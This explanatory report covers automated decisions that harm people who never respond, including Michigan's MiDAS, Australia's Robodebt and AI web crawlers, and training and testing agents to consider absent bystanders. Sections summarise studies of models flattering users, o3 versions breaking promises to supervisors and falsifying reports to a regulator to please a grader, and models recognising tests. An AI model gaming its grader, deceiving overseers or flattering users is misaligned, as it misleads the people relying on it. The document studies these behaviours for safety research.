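In July 2026, Meta announced an update to its AI glasses that shuts off the camera if somebody has tampered with the recording light. The glasses already refused to record with the light covered. *Meta added a privacy-safety feature to its AI glasses* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) also describes a report that Meta is testing glasses that would take a photo every few seconds, and that its executives have discussed leaving the light off during this. The update is worthwhile because it stops wearers from recording with a disabled light, but it doesn't help bystanders who are facing away and can't see the light.

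### Michigan's automated fraud findings

In 2013 Michigan introduced a system called MiDAS to find people who had cheated on unemployment benefits. The state's unemployment agency was under financial pressure. It had owed the federal government $3.8 billion after the recession, and auditors thought it might have overlooked millions of dollars in overpayments (University of Michigan, 2024).

*Cahoo v. Fast Enterprises LLC*, a case in the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan, describes how MiDAS worked. The system looked for discrepancies between the wages employers had paid and what people had claimed. When it found one, it sent the person a questionnaire, which she had to answer within 10 days on the agency's website or 14 days by post. If she didn't answer, the system concluded that she had intentionally deceived the agency. Some of the multiple-choice answers led to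 the same conclusion, even if she added that she had not meant to give false information.

She then had 30 days to appeal. If she did nothing, the agency demanded the money back with interest and a penalty of two to four times the overpayment. It could take the money from her tax refunds and wages.

Many people had little reason to watch for a questionnaire. Patti Jo Cahoo's benefits ended in June 2013, and the agency posted its questions to her online account in May 2014. She says she didn't see them. She admitted leaving the agency's letters unread and sometimes deleting its emails, because she was no longer claiming benefits. A year later the agency told her to repay $7,095 and added a penalty of $28,380.

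Kristen Mendyk had moved, and the agency wrote to her old address. It kept taking her wages and tax refunds even as the post office returned some of its letters. Mendyk later admitted fraud in a settlement, so her case isn't a clear error, but an innocent person who had moved would have missed the same letters.

The questionnaire also had no warning that failing to answer would count as fraud. A consulting firm had suggested making clear that an answer was required, and had recommended that the software only propose decisions, for staff to review.

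The state later re-examined 22,427 of the 53,633 cases that the system had flagged and found no fraud in 20,965, or 93%, according to Michigan Building Trades' *Enhanced state reviews take second look at 'false' unemployment claims* (2017). Many of the people cleared of fraud had still been overpaid, but had not lied to get the money. State of Michigan's *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017) reports that only 5% of the reversals were made because there had been no overpayment.

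Michigan's state auditors found that appeals had upheld only 8% of the fraud findings, and that poor notice had kept people from appealing in time (Open Minds' *Michigan's Automated Unemployment Claims System Wrongly Accused At Least 20,000 Of Fraud* (2017)). The 92% reversal rate on appeal was very close to the 93% error rate in the wider review. In Medicare Advantage, the reversal rate was more than 80%, but the sampled error rate was 13%. A high reversal rate is a good reason to investigate, but investigators can't infer the overall error rate from it.

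Michigan switched off automatic fraud decisions in August 2015 and later banned fraud findings based only on discrepancies identified by a computer. But in *Patti Cahoo v. SAS Institute, Inc* (2023), the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Sixth Circuit held that two agency supervisors were immune from the remaining plaintiffs' claims. These plaintiffs had received some notice and could appeal at several levels before the state took any money. The court did not decide whether the notices were constitutionally adequate. Whether people had a chance to object is a reasonable test of the two officials' personal liability, but a designer also has to ask how many people will use that chance.

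### Australia's Robodebt

The Australian government made a similar mistake on a larger scale. From 2015 to 2019, its Robodebt scheme compared the fortnightly earnings benefit recipients had reported with their annual income from tax records. When the two didn't match, it often divided the annual figure evenly across the year.

Suppose a student earned A$26,000 in the first half of a year, lost her job, and claimed benefits in the second half. Averaged over the year's 26 fortnights, her income is A$1,000 a fortnight, including the 13 in which she earned nothing. The system would calculate a debt as if she had hidden A$13,000 while claiming benefits.

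The government expected her to check the figures online and correct them, which could mean finding payslips several years old. If she didn't respond, it used the average. The Commonwealth Ombudsman, which investigates complaints about the government, reported in 2017 that the first letters had left out the helpline number and the fact that people could ask for more time. Some people had moved and never received a letter. Others assumed the government was right, and some no longer had the payslips to prove it wrong.

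When the Federal Court approved a settlement over Australia's Robodebt scheme in 2021, it found that the government had unlawfully claimed more than A$1.7 billion from about 433,000 people. The government had collected money from about 381,000 of them. A royal commission concluded in 2023 that the scheme was "neither fair nor legal". In 2025 the government agreed to pay victims a further A$475 million.

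Some people did appeal successfully. In 2017 Terry Carney, a member of the tribunal that heard benefit appeals, ruled in several cases that averaging did not prove a debt. His rulings were unpublished, and the government did not challenge them but kept using averaging for everyone else. It stopped using averaging as sole proof of a debt only in late 2019, while conceding a Federal Court test case. In the formula, *s* was high for the people who reached Carney, but their success did not help people who had not appealed.

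### Opting out of AI crawlers

Website owners face a similar burden from crawlers that supply AI companies with text and images by automatically copying web pages. An owner can refuse a crawler by naming it in a file called robots.txt. Crawlers are supposed to read this file first, but nothing forces them to obey it.

Website owners often learn about a crawler from the damage it does. Triplegangers, a seven-person company that sells 3D scans of human bodies, found its site offline in January 2025. TechCrunch reported that OpenAI's crawler had been sending tens of thousands of requests from about 600 internet addresses. Triplegangers' terms of use banned this, but its robots.txt file didn't name the crawler. The repair website iFixit said in 2024 that Anthropic's crawler had visited almost a million times in a day, and that the visits stopped after iFixit updated its robots.txt file.

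Read the Docs, which hosts manuals for free software, reported that one crawler downloaded 73 terabytes in May 2024 and cost it more than $5,000. When it blocked AI crawlers, daily traffic for its downloadable files fell by 75%, saving about $1,500 a month. Drew DeVault, who runs the software-hosting service SourceHut, wrote in 2025 that fighting crawlers took 20% to 100% of his time in a given week. Many of the crawlers ignored robots.txt and disguised themselves as ordinary visitors.

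These complaints come from badly affected sites, so they don't show what happens to a typical one. The sites' owners also have far more technical skill than most people. Enze Liu and colleagues surveyed 203 professional artists and found that most had never heard of robots.txt. They also found that many artists' websites run on services that don't let the artist edit the file. Even a crawler that always follows robots.txt would copy the work of an artist who has never heard of the opt-out.

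### The case for asking people to object

Notices, opt-outs and appeals are still worth having. They are usually cheap, since a company spends almost nothing to send an email or read a text file. They also let people make different choices, whereas a general ban would overrule a website owner who wants an AI company to use her work because it brings visitors.

Objections can also reveal errors that no designer foresaw. HHS OIG's *Medicare Advantage Organizations Overturned Nearly All Appealed Prior Authorization Denials* examined June 2024 requests for admission to nursing facilities, where patients recover after a hospital stay. Patients and doctors appealed only 18% of the denials, but insurers reversed 95% of the denials that were appealed. They reversed 97% of the appealed denials made by naviHealth, a contractor that handled half of all the requests. The few appeals gave inspectors a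 reason to look at the denials that nobody had appealed. Appeals help in this way only if somebody collects the results and acts on them, which the Australian government failed to do.

The safeguards also work much better when failing to respond does no harm. If a bank holds a suspicious payment until the customer confirms it, missing the message may inconvenience her, but it won't empty her account.

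### What European law gives an affected person

Since 25 May 2018, Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation, the EU's main data-protection law, has given people the right not to be subject to decisions that are made solely by automated means and have legal or similarly significant effects on them. Refusing a loan or rejecting a job application without human involvement can qualify. In 2023 the EU's Court of Justice described Article 22 as a prohibition in principle, which people don't have to invoke individually. It also held that a credit score can itself be such a decision if a lender relies on it heavily.

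Where the prohibition applies, it protects even a person who says nothing. But an organisation may make such decisions if they are necessary for a contract, if the person has explicitly consented, or if a law with suitable safeguards allows them. In the first two cases, the organisation must let her obtain human intervention, give her point of view and contest the decision. She has to ask for these, so her protection again depends on *n* and *o*. Article 22 also doesn't cover decisions in which a human plays a real part, even if that human usually follows the software's recommendation.

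Article 86 of the AI Act covers some of these mixed decisions, where an organisation relies on the output of certain high-risk AI systems, including many used in hiring, credit and public benefits. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects that the person considers harmful to her health, safety or fundamental rights. She can then demand a clear explanation of the AI system's role and the main elements of the decision. The right covers only an explanation, so she needs another law to get the decision changed.

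Article 86's application date was 2 August 2026, but EU lawmakers agreed that year to postpone the main rules on these high-risk systems to 2 December 2027. These include the rules that define which systems count as high-risk, so it is doubtful that anyone can make much use of Article 86 before then. The duty to tell people that such a system is involved in decisions about them is also postponed, so a rejected applicant may not know that there is anything to ask about.

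### When nobody answers

A designer can choose what happens when a person doesn't respond. *Smart Webcam Cover* (Do, Park and colleagues, 2021) reports that 61.5% of 200 people surveyed sometimes forgot to put the cover back on their webcam. The researchers designed a film that covers the lens by default and turns clear only when the user wants the camera. It protects people who never notice the indicator light, though the researchers tested it with a video prototype and only 20 people.

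Cloudflare, which handles traffic for a large share of the world's websites, made a similar change in July 2025, when it began blocking known AI crawlers from new customers' sites unless the owner allows them. An artist who uses the service no longer needs to know about robots.txt to keep these crawlers out, although a crawler that hides its identity may still get through. Wang and colleagues also suggest automatic protection from camera glasses in sensitive places where people are especially vulnerable.

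Some legal safeguards stop an action only if the person affected objects. In *Goldberg v. Kelly* (1970), the US Supreme Court required a hearing before a state cut off welfare payments. Under the federal rules that followed, payments continued during a dispute if the recipient asked for a hearing in time, so someone who never opened the notice could still lose them. American law gives soldiers some protection even if they don't respond. If a defendant away on military service doesn't appear in a civil case, the court can't rule against her by default until it has appointed a lawyer for her. The person suing must also state whether she is in the military, so she doesn't have to tell the court herself.

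Medicare Advantage does something similar at the second stage of an appeal. If an insurer upholds its own denial, the case goes automatically to an independent reviewer. KFF notes that insurers reversed 67% of appealed denials in Medicare Advantage, compared with 47% in Medicaid managed care (private plans for people with low incomes) and 43% in the insurance marketplaces created by the Affordable Care Act, neither of which has this automatic review. Federal inspectors have suggested that insurers are more careful when they know an outsider will check, though the patients and treatments also differ between programs. Patients still have to make the first appeal, and most never do.

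Stopping whenever nobody answers has drawbacks. If Michigan had dropped every case in which a claimant ignored the questionnaire, people who had committed fraud could have escaped by throwing it away. Crawlers also supply search engines and archives, so blocking them all by default would make many websites hard to find.

Michigan would have done better to have a member of staff review the file whenever someone didn't reply, as the consultants' plan would have required. If each review took half an hour, all 53,633 flagged cases would have needed roughly eight employees over the 22 months that the automatic decisions ran. The computer system cost $47 million, according to FOX 17's *State audit shows UIA computer failures* (2016). The reviewers would have needed instructions to look for evidence of intent, because staff who applied the system's own rules would also have treated silence as fraud.

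## Training software agents to consider people who are absent

A company can decide in advance what its software does when nobody answers a notice. But an agent that sends email and books travel will face situations nobody planned for, so it would help if the agent itself considered people outside the conversation. The usual ways of training language models do little to encourage this.

After a model has learned to predict text, developers train it further by having its answers scored and adjusting it so that high-scoring answers become more likely. The score may come from a user who clicks a thumbs-up, a paid rater who compares two answers, or a grader (software that checks the work). Absent people affected by an answer hardly ever score it. If an agent cancels the wrong woman's flight, its user may give it full marks long before she reaches the airport.

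Raters can consider people who are absent, and developers often tell them to mark down harmful answers. But raters can only mark down harm they can see. If an agent finds one booking and cancels it, the transcript looks like good service even if the cancellation harms someone it doesn't mention. A penalty for harming bystanders teaches a software agent nothing if the harm never affects its score. Robots that train among people who always jump clear have the same problem, because they never hit anyone and so never receive the penalty.

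### Advice about someone who isn't there

The gap is easiest to see in personal advice, which is often about a third person. Cheng, Lee and colleagues measured how often 11 AI models endorsed what a user had done or planned to do (*Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, 2026). On general advice questions, human advisers endorsed the user's actions or plans 39% of the time, and the models' average was 48 percentage points higher.

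The researchers also tested the models on 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and readers vote on who was in the wrong. Readers had voted against the writer in all of the chosen posts, but the models sided with the writer in 51% of them. The readers had also heard only the writer's side, so an adviser who hears one side of a conflict doesn't have to agree with it.

In one of the cases, described by The Decoder, someone asks whether it was all right to hang their rubbish on a tree in a park without bins. Reddit users and OpenAI's GPT-4o both answered the question, with no input from whoever had to take the bag down. The top Reddit reply explained that visitors to a park without bins are expected to take their rubbish home. GPT-4o raised no objection and praised the writer's intention to clean up.

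In three experiments with 2,405 people, Cheng and colleagues tested how flattery affects the people who receive it. In the most realistic one, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a model that either endorsed or disapproved of their behaviour. People who talked to the flattering model rated themselves about 1 point more in the right on a seven-point scale, and half a point less willing to apologise or make amends. The effects were larger in imagined conflicts. When participants wrote to the other person, 75% of those who received criticism apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who received flattery.

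The flattering replies were less likely to mention the other person's point of view, which may be part of the reason. People still rated their quality 9% to 15% higher and were more inclined to use the model again. Training a model on such ratings will therefore tend to make it more flattering, and the friend who never got an apology does not get to rate the replies.

An earlier version by Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) covered two of the experiments. The journal version added a third, in which telling people whether a reply came from an AI or a human made no significant difference to its effect on their judgement. Labelling replies this way is therefore unlikely to protect the absent friend.

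The experiments had no neutral adviser, so part of the difference may come from criticism making people more apologetic. Nobody checked who was at fault in the real conflicts, so some of those apologies may not have been owed. The models are from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may flatter less, but the incentive to flatter remains wherever developers train on users' ratings.

### Models that side with the grader

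A model may learn to work out what an automated grader rewards and do that, regardless of what anyone else wants, even though the grader can't be flattered. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) tested for this in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* by changing what models believed about their grader.

The researchers made two copies of a model and trained each on thousands of invented documents, such as news articles and company memos. In the first copy's documents, the grader rewarded finishing the task no matter what, while OpenAI's leadership wanted honesty. The second copy's documents reversed these preferences. Each copy was then given a coding job and had to promise a supervisor that it would not use a certain editing tool, though finishing the job meant breaking that promise. The first copy should keep the promise more often than the second if the model follows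 its developers, and less often if it follows its grader.

The researchers used versions of OpenAI's o3 model saved at different points in a training run without safety training. The table shows how often each version broke its promise.

| Version of o3 | Believes the grader wants the task finished | Believes the grader wants honesty | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
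| Late in training | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The pattern was similar in a second test, where the model could falsify reports to a regulator. On 14 coding tests, the later versions also sided more with the grader on programming style, such as which quotation marks to use, though the increase was small or uncertain on some tests.

The parties in these experiments were the grader, users, OpenAI's leadership and, as a control, some fictional EU laws. None of them was a bystander, so we can't directly infer how a model would treat one. But a model that breaks a promise to its own supervisor because it predicts the grader would approve seems unlikely to protect a stranger whose welfare doesn't affect the grade. The 9% figure is more encouraging. If a grader counted harm to absent people, and the model had learned this, the model's behaviour might change a great deal, at least while it predicted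 that it would be graded.

### Penalties for side effects

One way to count such harm is to penalise an agent for changing the world more than its task requires. Researchers have tested this mostly in gridworlds, which are small simulated boards where an agent moves one square at a time. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, use this reward:

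total reward = task reward − β × *d*

The designer chooses β, and *d* measures how many options the agent has closed off:

*d* = average over all situations *s* of max(*R*(baseline, *s*) − *R*(now, *s*), 0)

*R*(*x*, *s*) is how easily the agent could get from situation *x* to situation *s*. It is 1 if the agent is already there, smaller if getting there takes many steps, and 0 if it is impossible. Breaking a vase puts every situation with an intact vase out of reach, so the agent walks around the vase.

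If the baseline for measuring an agent's side effects is the starting situation, the agent has a reason to stop other people from changing anything. In one test, an agent passing through a sushi restaurant takes a dish off the conveyor belt so that a customer can't eat it, because eating is irreversible. Krakovna and colleagues avoid this by comparing the effects of each action with the effects of doing nothing at that moment.

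Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, measure the agent's ability to pursue a set of extra goals instead. Their method is called attainable utility preservation:

penalty = sum over the extra goals of |*Q*(action) − *Q*(doing nothing)|

total reward = task reward − λ × penalty / scale

Here *Q* is how well the agent could go on to achieve an extra goal, the designer chooses λ, and the scale keeps the penalty in proportion. The extra goals can be random. Five were enough to discourage side effects, because an action that ruins one goal tends to ruin others. In one test, a person paces across the agent's route and disappears from the board if the agent bumps into them. The penalty can protect this person, but only for the same reason it protects a crate, which is that the loss would change what the agent can do later.

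Both methods measure the agent's own options, which can be very different from a bystander's. Suppose an airline's agent cancels the wrong Sophia Silva's flight and could rebook her in one step. If *R* falls by 10% for each step, the cancellation lowers *R* by at most 0.1 for situations in which she has a seat. If the designer doesn't discount for extra steps, the penalty is zero until somebody else buys the seat. But Silva can't rebook herself, because she doesn't know her flight was cancelled.

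These penalties also don't help the agent work out which Sophia Silva's flight to leave alone. Cancelling either woman's flight closes off about the same number of options, so a higher β discourages the right cancellation as much as the wrong one. The penalties are more useful against actions the agent can't undo, such as deleting a company's database and its backups, provided the agent knows what it is deleting.

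### Counting other people's prospects

Alamdari, Klassen and colleagues (2021), in *Be Considerate*, have the agent care about what others will be able to do afterwards. When it finishes its task, it receives an extra reward. Leaving out a discount for delay, the total is

reward = α₁ × own reward + α₂ × expected future return of the others

A "return" is the total points someone goes on to collect. The agent doesn't need to know exactly who the others are or what they want, because the expected return is an average over several possibilities. The weights α₁ and α₂ are called caring coefficients.

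In one gridworld, two agents each have to build a box in a factory that has only one key. They work at the same time and lose a point for every step, and the second loses another 100 points if it never gets the key. The table shows what the first agent learned with α₁ set to 1.

| α₂ | What the first agent does | First agent | Second agent | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Below 1/90 | Leaves with the key | −24 | −123 | −147 |
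| 1/90 to 1 | Returns the key on its way out | −25 | −33 | −58 |
| Above 1 | Lets the other agent go first | −33 | −25 | −58 |

The first agent loses 1 point by returning the key and saves the second agent 90, so it will return the key even if it gives the second agent's points very little weight. Much of the harm to bystanders may be just as easy to prevent. For example, a software agent that takes a few seconds to check a second record before cancelling a flight can spare someone a ruined trip.

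A large weight can also cause problems. In another example, an agent that gives a large weight to a neighbour's flowers builds a fence around them, and a third person then has to take a longer route.

The method needs an estimate of the others' prospects, and that estimate can reintroduce the assumption that people will get out of the way. In the experiment with the key, the second agent follows a sensible programme of collecting its materials, going to where the key should be, and waiting there. A designer estimating a real person's prospects may similarly assume that the person copes well.

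Suppose an action would gain the user 10 points but cancel a stranger's booking. The designer assumes that she will see the cancellation and rebook, at a cost of 5 points. An agent that gives both people equal weight goes ahead. But if 30% of people don't see the message and lose 100 points, the average loss is

0.7 × 5 + 0.3 × 100 = 33.5

The agent meets its formula's definition of considerate but still does more than three times as much harm as good. A car designed to be courteous makes the same mistake when it relies on a cyclist to brake.

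In *Towards Empathic Deep Q-Learning*, by Bussmann, Heinerman and Lehman (2019), an agent imagines swapping places with the other party and estimates how well it would do there if it chose its own best actions. In a gridworld where a robot and a cat can hurt each other, robots that gave more weight to how they would fare in the cat's place hurt it less often, though they took longer to learn to survive. This method works when both parties can move in the same ways. A nimble robot that imagined itself in the place of someone with a walking frame would see little danger, because it would picture itself stepping aside. Bussmann and colleagues suggest letting the other party signal when it has been badly hurt, which would correct some mistakes, but only for those able to send the signal.

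Alamdari and colleagues offer a variant that could help, in which the agent considers the worst of the possible futures instead of the average. If the designer includes a future in which the stranger never sees the message, the agent counts a loss of 100 and leaves her booking alone. *Being Considerate as a Pathway Towards Pluralistic Alignment for Agentic AI* (Alamdari, Klassen and colleagues, 2024) describes a robot cook in a shared student kitchen, where one resident may have a severe allergy. The worst case is a good guide there, but elsewhere it could stop an agent from acting at all, since almost any action has some conceivable bad result for somebody.

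*When Assisting One Disempowers Another* (Yang, Cakmak and colleagues, 2025) studies how an assistant trained for one user affects a bystander. It measures the bystander's "empowerment", or how much her actions affect where she ends up. She has 2 bits of empowerment if her moves decide which of four equally likely squares she reaches, and none if she ends up in the same square whatever she tries.

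The assistants moved boxes around small, randomly generated boards and earned reward only for helping the user. Depending on the assistant's powers and how the researchers defined helping, the bystander had less control on 27% to 96% of the boards than she had with an assistant that acted at random. Some assistants stayed on the square she was trying to reach. On one board she started trapped in a corner, and the assistant left her there because freeing her would not have helped the user. A penalty that compares each action with doing nothing would not have penalized the assistant for leaving her trapped.

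An assistant's objective can matter as much as its abilities. The highest and lowest rates of reduced bystander control both came from assistants that could freeze the bystander for three steps. An assistant that tried to work out the user's goal and help with it reduced the bystander's control on 96% of boards, while one that tried to maximise the user's control did so on 27%. Yang and colleagues suggest that the second assistant's calculations already allowed for a bystander who moved at random, so it had less to gain from freezing her.

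In a further test, the assistant's reward counted the user's and the bystander's control equally. On boards where the ordinary assistant had reduced the bystander's control, the new reward increased it in 52% of cases and made no significant difference in the rest, but the user reached fewer goals.

A person who can't act has zero empowerment whatever the assistant does. An assistant that maximises empowerment therefore has no reason to protect someone who is unconscious, or who doesn't know there is anything to act on.

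### What developers' rules say about outsiders

Developers also describe in plain language how their models should treat people who aren't users. In the constitution it published for its Claude models in January 2026, Anthropic asks Claude to stay considerate towards people who are not its principals. In a negotiation, for example, Claude should be honest with the other side but not represent its interests. When a user's wishes conflict with other people's wellbeing, Anthropic compares Claude to a contractor who builds what clients want but follows the safety codes that protect others. Claude should weigh how likely, severe and reversible a harm is, how many people it would affect and whether they consented.

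OpenAI's equivalent is the Model Spec. Under the 2025 version, agents should carry out tasks with as few unintended side effects as possible and tell the user about significant ones. Telling the user helps a bystander if the user cares about her, but the warning doesn't go to her.

Both sets of rules treat a message from an outsider as information, not as an instruction. This is sensible, because otherwise anyone could take over an agent by sending it an email. But a bystander who writes "Stop", as Guido van Rossum did, therefore has no authority over the agent and depends on its judgement or its operator's.

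These rules give raters and graders a useful standard to score against. They work best when the harm is visible in the conversation, such as when a user wants help deceiving a relative. A grader who applies them still won't know about a second booking that nobody looked up.

A rule may also have little effect if the grader rewards something else. In the experiment by Højmark and colleagues, the late version of o3 was given documents that plainly stated OpenAI's leadership wanted honesty, but it still broke its promise 87% of the time. That version had no safety training, so the result probably overstates the problem in released models. A developer who wants a model to consider outsiders should make sure that the scoring rewards doing so.

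### A training task in which nobody complains

Robots became much safer around unresponsive people after practising among simulated people who ignored them. Developers could similarly train software agents on tasks where the affected person never replies and the score includes what happens to her afterwards. Success with robots doesn't guarantee that this would work for language models.

Suppose Tom and Priya have booked a holiday cabin for their two families, under Tom's account. Tom tells his agent that he can't go and asks it to cancel. The agent can read the booking, search Tom's messages, ask him a question, transfer the booking to Priya or cancel it. In some runs, the messages show that Priya's family dropped out last week. In others, they show that she has just asked for directions to the cabin.

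Priya doesn't reply to anything before the task ends. The simulator then moves the clock forward to the holiday and records whether her family arrived at a cabin they no longer had. This result counts towards the score, but the agent can't see it while working.

Suppose Tom gains 10 points if the agent cancels the booking, but only 8 if it transfers the booking, because he then waits longer to get his money back. He loses 1 point if the agent checks first. Priya loses 40 points if her family arrives to find no cabin, and she is still planning to go in 30% of runs. An agent that checks always learns whether she is going, then transfers the booking if she is and cancels it otherwise. The table gives the average score under three ways of training.

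| What the agent does | Only Tom's result counts | Priya's counts, and she usually objects in time | Priya's counts, and she never responds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cancels at once | 10 | 8.8 | −2 |
| Checks first | 8.4 | 8.4 | 8.4 |
| Refuses | 0 | 0 | 0 |

In the middle column, Priya notices the cancellation and gets the cabin back nine times out of ten. Although the score counts her losses in full, the agent still learns to cancel without checking, because her complaints prevent most of those losses. It learns to check only in the last column. A well-meaning developer could therefore include bystanders in the score and still train an agent that depends on them to object.

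In some runs, the absent person should answer the agent's messages, or the agent will learn that writing to people is pointless. The agent must also be able to find the information that distinguishes the two kinds of run. Otherwise, it can only become more or less cautious in both.

In a published study closely related to this proposal, Yang and colleagues measured harm that the assistant's reward left out, then tried including it. But the study used boxes on a board, and its bystander kept moving towards her goals. AI companies may already train on tasks more like Tom's, but they publish few details of their training.

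### Refusals, recognisable tests and disputed harms

An agent trained this way might refuse too much or keep asking questions. In Tom's case, if *p* is the chance that Priya is still going, refusing is worth 0, checking is worth 9 − 2*p*, and cancelling at once is worth 10 − 40*p*. Refusing is never the best choice, because checking is always worth at least 7, and cancelling at once is better than checking when *p* is below 1 in 38.

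If the agent had no way to check, however, it would do best to refuse whenever *p* was above 1 in 4. So some excessive refusals would come from poor tools, as they did in the simulated shop where agents couldn't tell customers apart.

Conflicts like this are much rarer in practice than in training, which is a harder problem. An agent trained on runs where Priya loses her cabin 30% of the time may treat every cancellation as suspect. Developers can add many ordinary runs in which caution only lowers the score, but this makes the harmful cases rare, so the agent learns from them more slowly. Developers would have to measure unnecessary questions and refusals alongside harm to bystanders, and accept some of both.

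The agent might also learn to recognise when it is being tested. Højmark and colleagues show models doing this in a few hand-picked transcripts, including one in which a model treats a conflict between grader and user as a trap and picks the side it expects will look good. An agent could learn that bookings with two names are graded for kindness, and remain careless about everything else. Varying the tasks would help, but Højmark and colleagues point out that a model that correctly guesses what the grader wants scores as well as one that has the intended values. More tasks alone may therefore not distinguish the two.

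Their own method might show what the training taught the agent. A developer could make two copies of the trained agent and give one of them documents saying that the grader counts harm to absent people but users want speed. The other copy would get documents saying that the grader rewards speed but users want harm to absent people counted. If the first copy checks Priya's plans and the second doesn't, the training has mainly taught the agent about its grader.

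An agent may also learn to avoid only the harms it has practised. For this reason, *SafeLife 1.0* (2019), a set of simulated worlds for studying side effects, leaves the harms it measures out of the agent's reward. The paper notes that an agent could trivially be taught to avoid the side effects in the test by penalising them, but that the real world has more side effects than anyone can list. Developers should therefore keep some kinds of harm out of training and test whether the agent avoids them anyway. For example, an agent that has practised on cabins and flights might be tested on whether it leaves a stranger's files alone.

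People also disagree about what counts as harm. Priya's lost cabin is an easy case because she had paid for it. If Tom's agent books the last table at a restaurant, somebody else goes without, but few people would say the agent wronged them. One version of Alamdari and colleagues' formula penalises the agent only for leaving others worse off than before, and it would count both cases as harm. A better rule for many tasks is to penalise only the loss of things people already had a right to, such as a booking, their money, the privacy of their address or a true account of what they have done.

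That leaves out harms that don't deprive anyone of something they were entitled to, such as when a friend misses an apology or a restaurant wastes an afternoon. It also requires someone to decide how many of Tom's points equal one of Priya's. Yang and colleagues gave the two people equal weight and acknowledge that there is no correct answer to calibrate against. Developers could publish the weights they use, so that people who are never in the conversation, or groups that represent them, can at least dispute those weights.

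## Testing whether an agent depends on other people's reactions

Outsiders can see from the published weights how much an agent is supposed to care about them, but testers have to put the agent in front of someone who does nothing to find out how it treats that person. The basic test runs the same situation three times, changing only whether the other person reacts promptly, late, or never. Everyone starts in the same place each time, and the agent has the same information and tools.

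The reactivity gap is then

gap = failure rate when people never react − failure rate when they react promptly

A failure could be a robot hitting a pedestrian or a stranger losing a booking. For the robots Yao and colleagues trained, the gap was about 49 or about 3 percentage points, depending on the crowd used in training.

Testers need to report the agent's failure rate with people who react, its failure rate with people who don't, and how often it finishes its task. A small gap between the two failure rates isn't enough. An agent that harms 30% of the people who react and 31% of those who don't has a gap of one point, but it is dangerous to everybody. A car that never leaves its parking space has a gap of zero without completing any trips.

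The late version needs its own test because its result may not fall between the other two. Suppose a robot detects that a pedestrian isn't giving way and steers to pass behind her. If she notices it at that moment and steps back, she steps into its new path. A robot could avoid people who react at once and people who never react, and still hit someone who reacts after two seconds.

### Why an average is not enough

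The next table uses invented figures for two cars. Each cell gives the share of test runs that end in a collision.

| People in the test | Car A | Car B |
|---|---|---|
| React promptly (90%) | 0.1% | 0.9% |
| React late (8%) | 0.5% | 1.0% |
| Never react (2%) | 40% | 2% |
| Everyone | 0.93% | 0.93% |

The averages are identical, although car A hits two in five of the people who never react. If testers report a separate rate for each group, a city can use its own mix of people to work out the risk on its streets. The average alone is reliable only if that mix resembles the tester's.

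### Dummies that never step aside

Carmakers already face one test of this kind. Euro NCAP, which rates the safety of new cars in Europe, has tested automatic braking for pedestrians since 2016. A moving platform carries a soft dummy across the road at a fixed speed, timed so that the car must brake to avoid hitting it. The dummy never slows down or jumps back, so the result depends entirely on the car.

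In the United States, NHTSA finalised a rule in 2024 that requires automatic braking. In the pedestrian tests, the car must not touch the dummy, whereas Euro NCAP gives partial credit for slowing down. The tests include an adult crossing in daylight and in the dark, and a child who runs out from behind parked cars. The rule gave most manufacturers until September 2029 to comply. The industry's main trade group sued in January 2025 to overturn it.

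Results can vary greatly from one dummy to another. When the American Automobile Association tested four mid-size cars in 2019, they hit an adult dummy crossing in daylight in 60% of runs at 20 mph, and a child dummy that darted out from between two parked cars in 89%. Braking systems have since improved, but they still have gaps. In January 2025 the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety reported night-time tests of three cars with a dummy in different clothes. Two of the cars hit the dummy in more than 80% of runs, and reflective strips like those on road workers' clothing made one of them fail to slow down at all.

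The American rule uses only dummies of a standing adult and a standing child, so a car could pass every test without being tested on a wheelchair user or someone lying in the road. Adding dummies for these cases would be cheap compared with developing a driverless car.

### Replayed and reactive traffic in simulation

Engineers can run far more tests in simulation, but they have to decide how the simulated people behave. nuPlan, a widely used benchmark, takes scenes from more than 1,000 hours of recorded driving and lets a planner drive one of the cars. The other vehicles can either repeat their recorded movements or follow a simple rule that adjusts their speed to the vehicle ahead. In both settings, pedestrians keep to their recorded paths.

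*nuPlan-R* (Peng, Yao and colleagues, 2025) replaced the simple rule with a model that learned from recordings how drivers respond. The table shows scores out of 100, combining safety, progress and comfort, on a set of hard scenes. The replay scores come from Zheng and colleagues, who developed Diffusion-Planner, one of the planners in the table.

| What controls the tested car | Replayed traffic | Rule-based reactive traffic | Learned reactive traffic |
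|---|---|---|---|
| The recorded human driver's path | 86.0 | 68.8 | 85.9 |
| PDM-Closed, a rule-based planner | 65.1 | 75.2 | 67.3 |
| PlanTF, a learned planner | 69.7 | 60.3 | 73.4 |
| Diffusion-Planner, a learned planner | 76.0 | 68.8 | 75.7 |

PDM-Closed scores 10 points higher when the other drivers follow the simple rule than when they replay their recorded driving. It plans with the same rule, and Peng and colleagues suggest that planners like this benefit from simplified traffic. Most of the advantage disappears when the simulated drivers behave more like people.

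The first row shows that the word "reactive" can mislead. The recorded human driver caused little trouble in the original scene, but the same path loses 17 points among rule-based drivers. Those drivers respond only to what is ahead in their lane, so at a junction they may drive into a car that real drivers would have let through. The scores would therefore mean little without a description of what the simulated drivers can notice and do.

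The choice of scenes matters too. The hard set in *Driving is a Game* (Distelzweig, Wang and colleagues, 2025) contains the 20 scenes out of 100 of each type on which PDM-Closed did worst. This may exaggerate the differences in PDM-Closed's row. On a random set of scenes, PDM-Closed scores between 90 and 92 in all three kinds of traffic.

Replayed traffic can also be unfair to the agent being tested. *ReactSim-Bench* (Zhang, Peng and colleagues, 2026) gave the tested car a new path in 2,636 scenes, such as changing lanes or slowing down when the original driver hadn't. It kept only paths that a car could physically follow and that other drivers could reasonably be expected to cope with. When the other vehicles repeated their recorded movements, the car was in a collision in 83% of the scenes. Many of these collisions would never happen on a road, because a driver who saw a car moving into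 her lane would brake.

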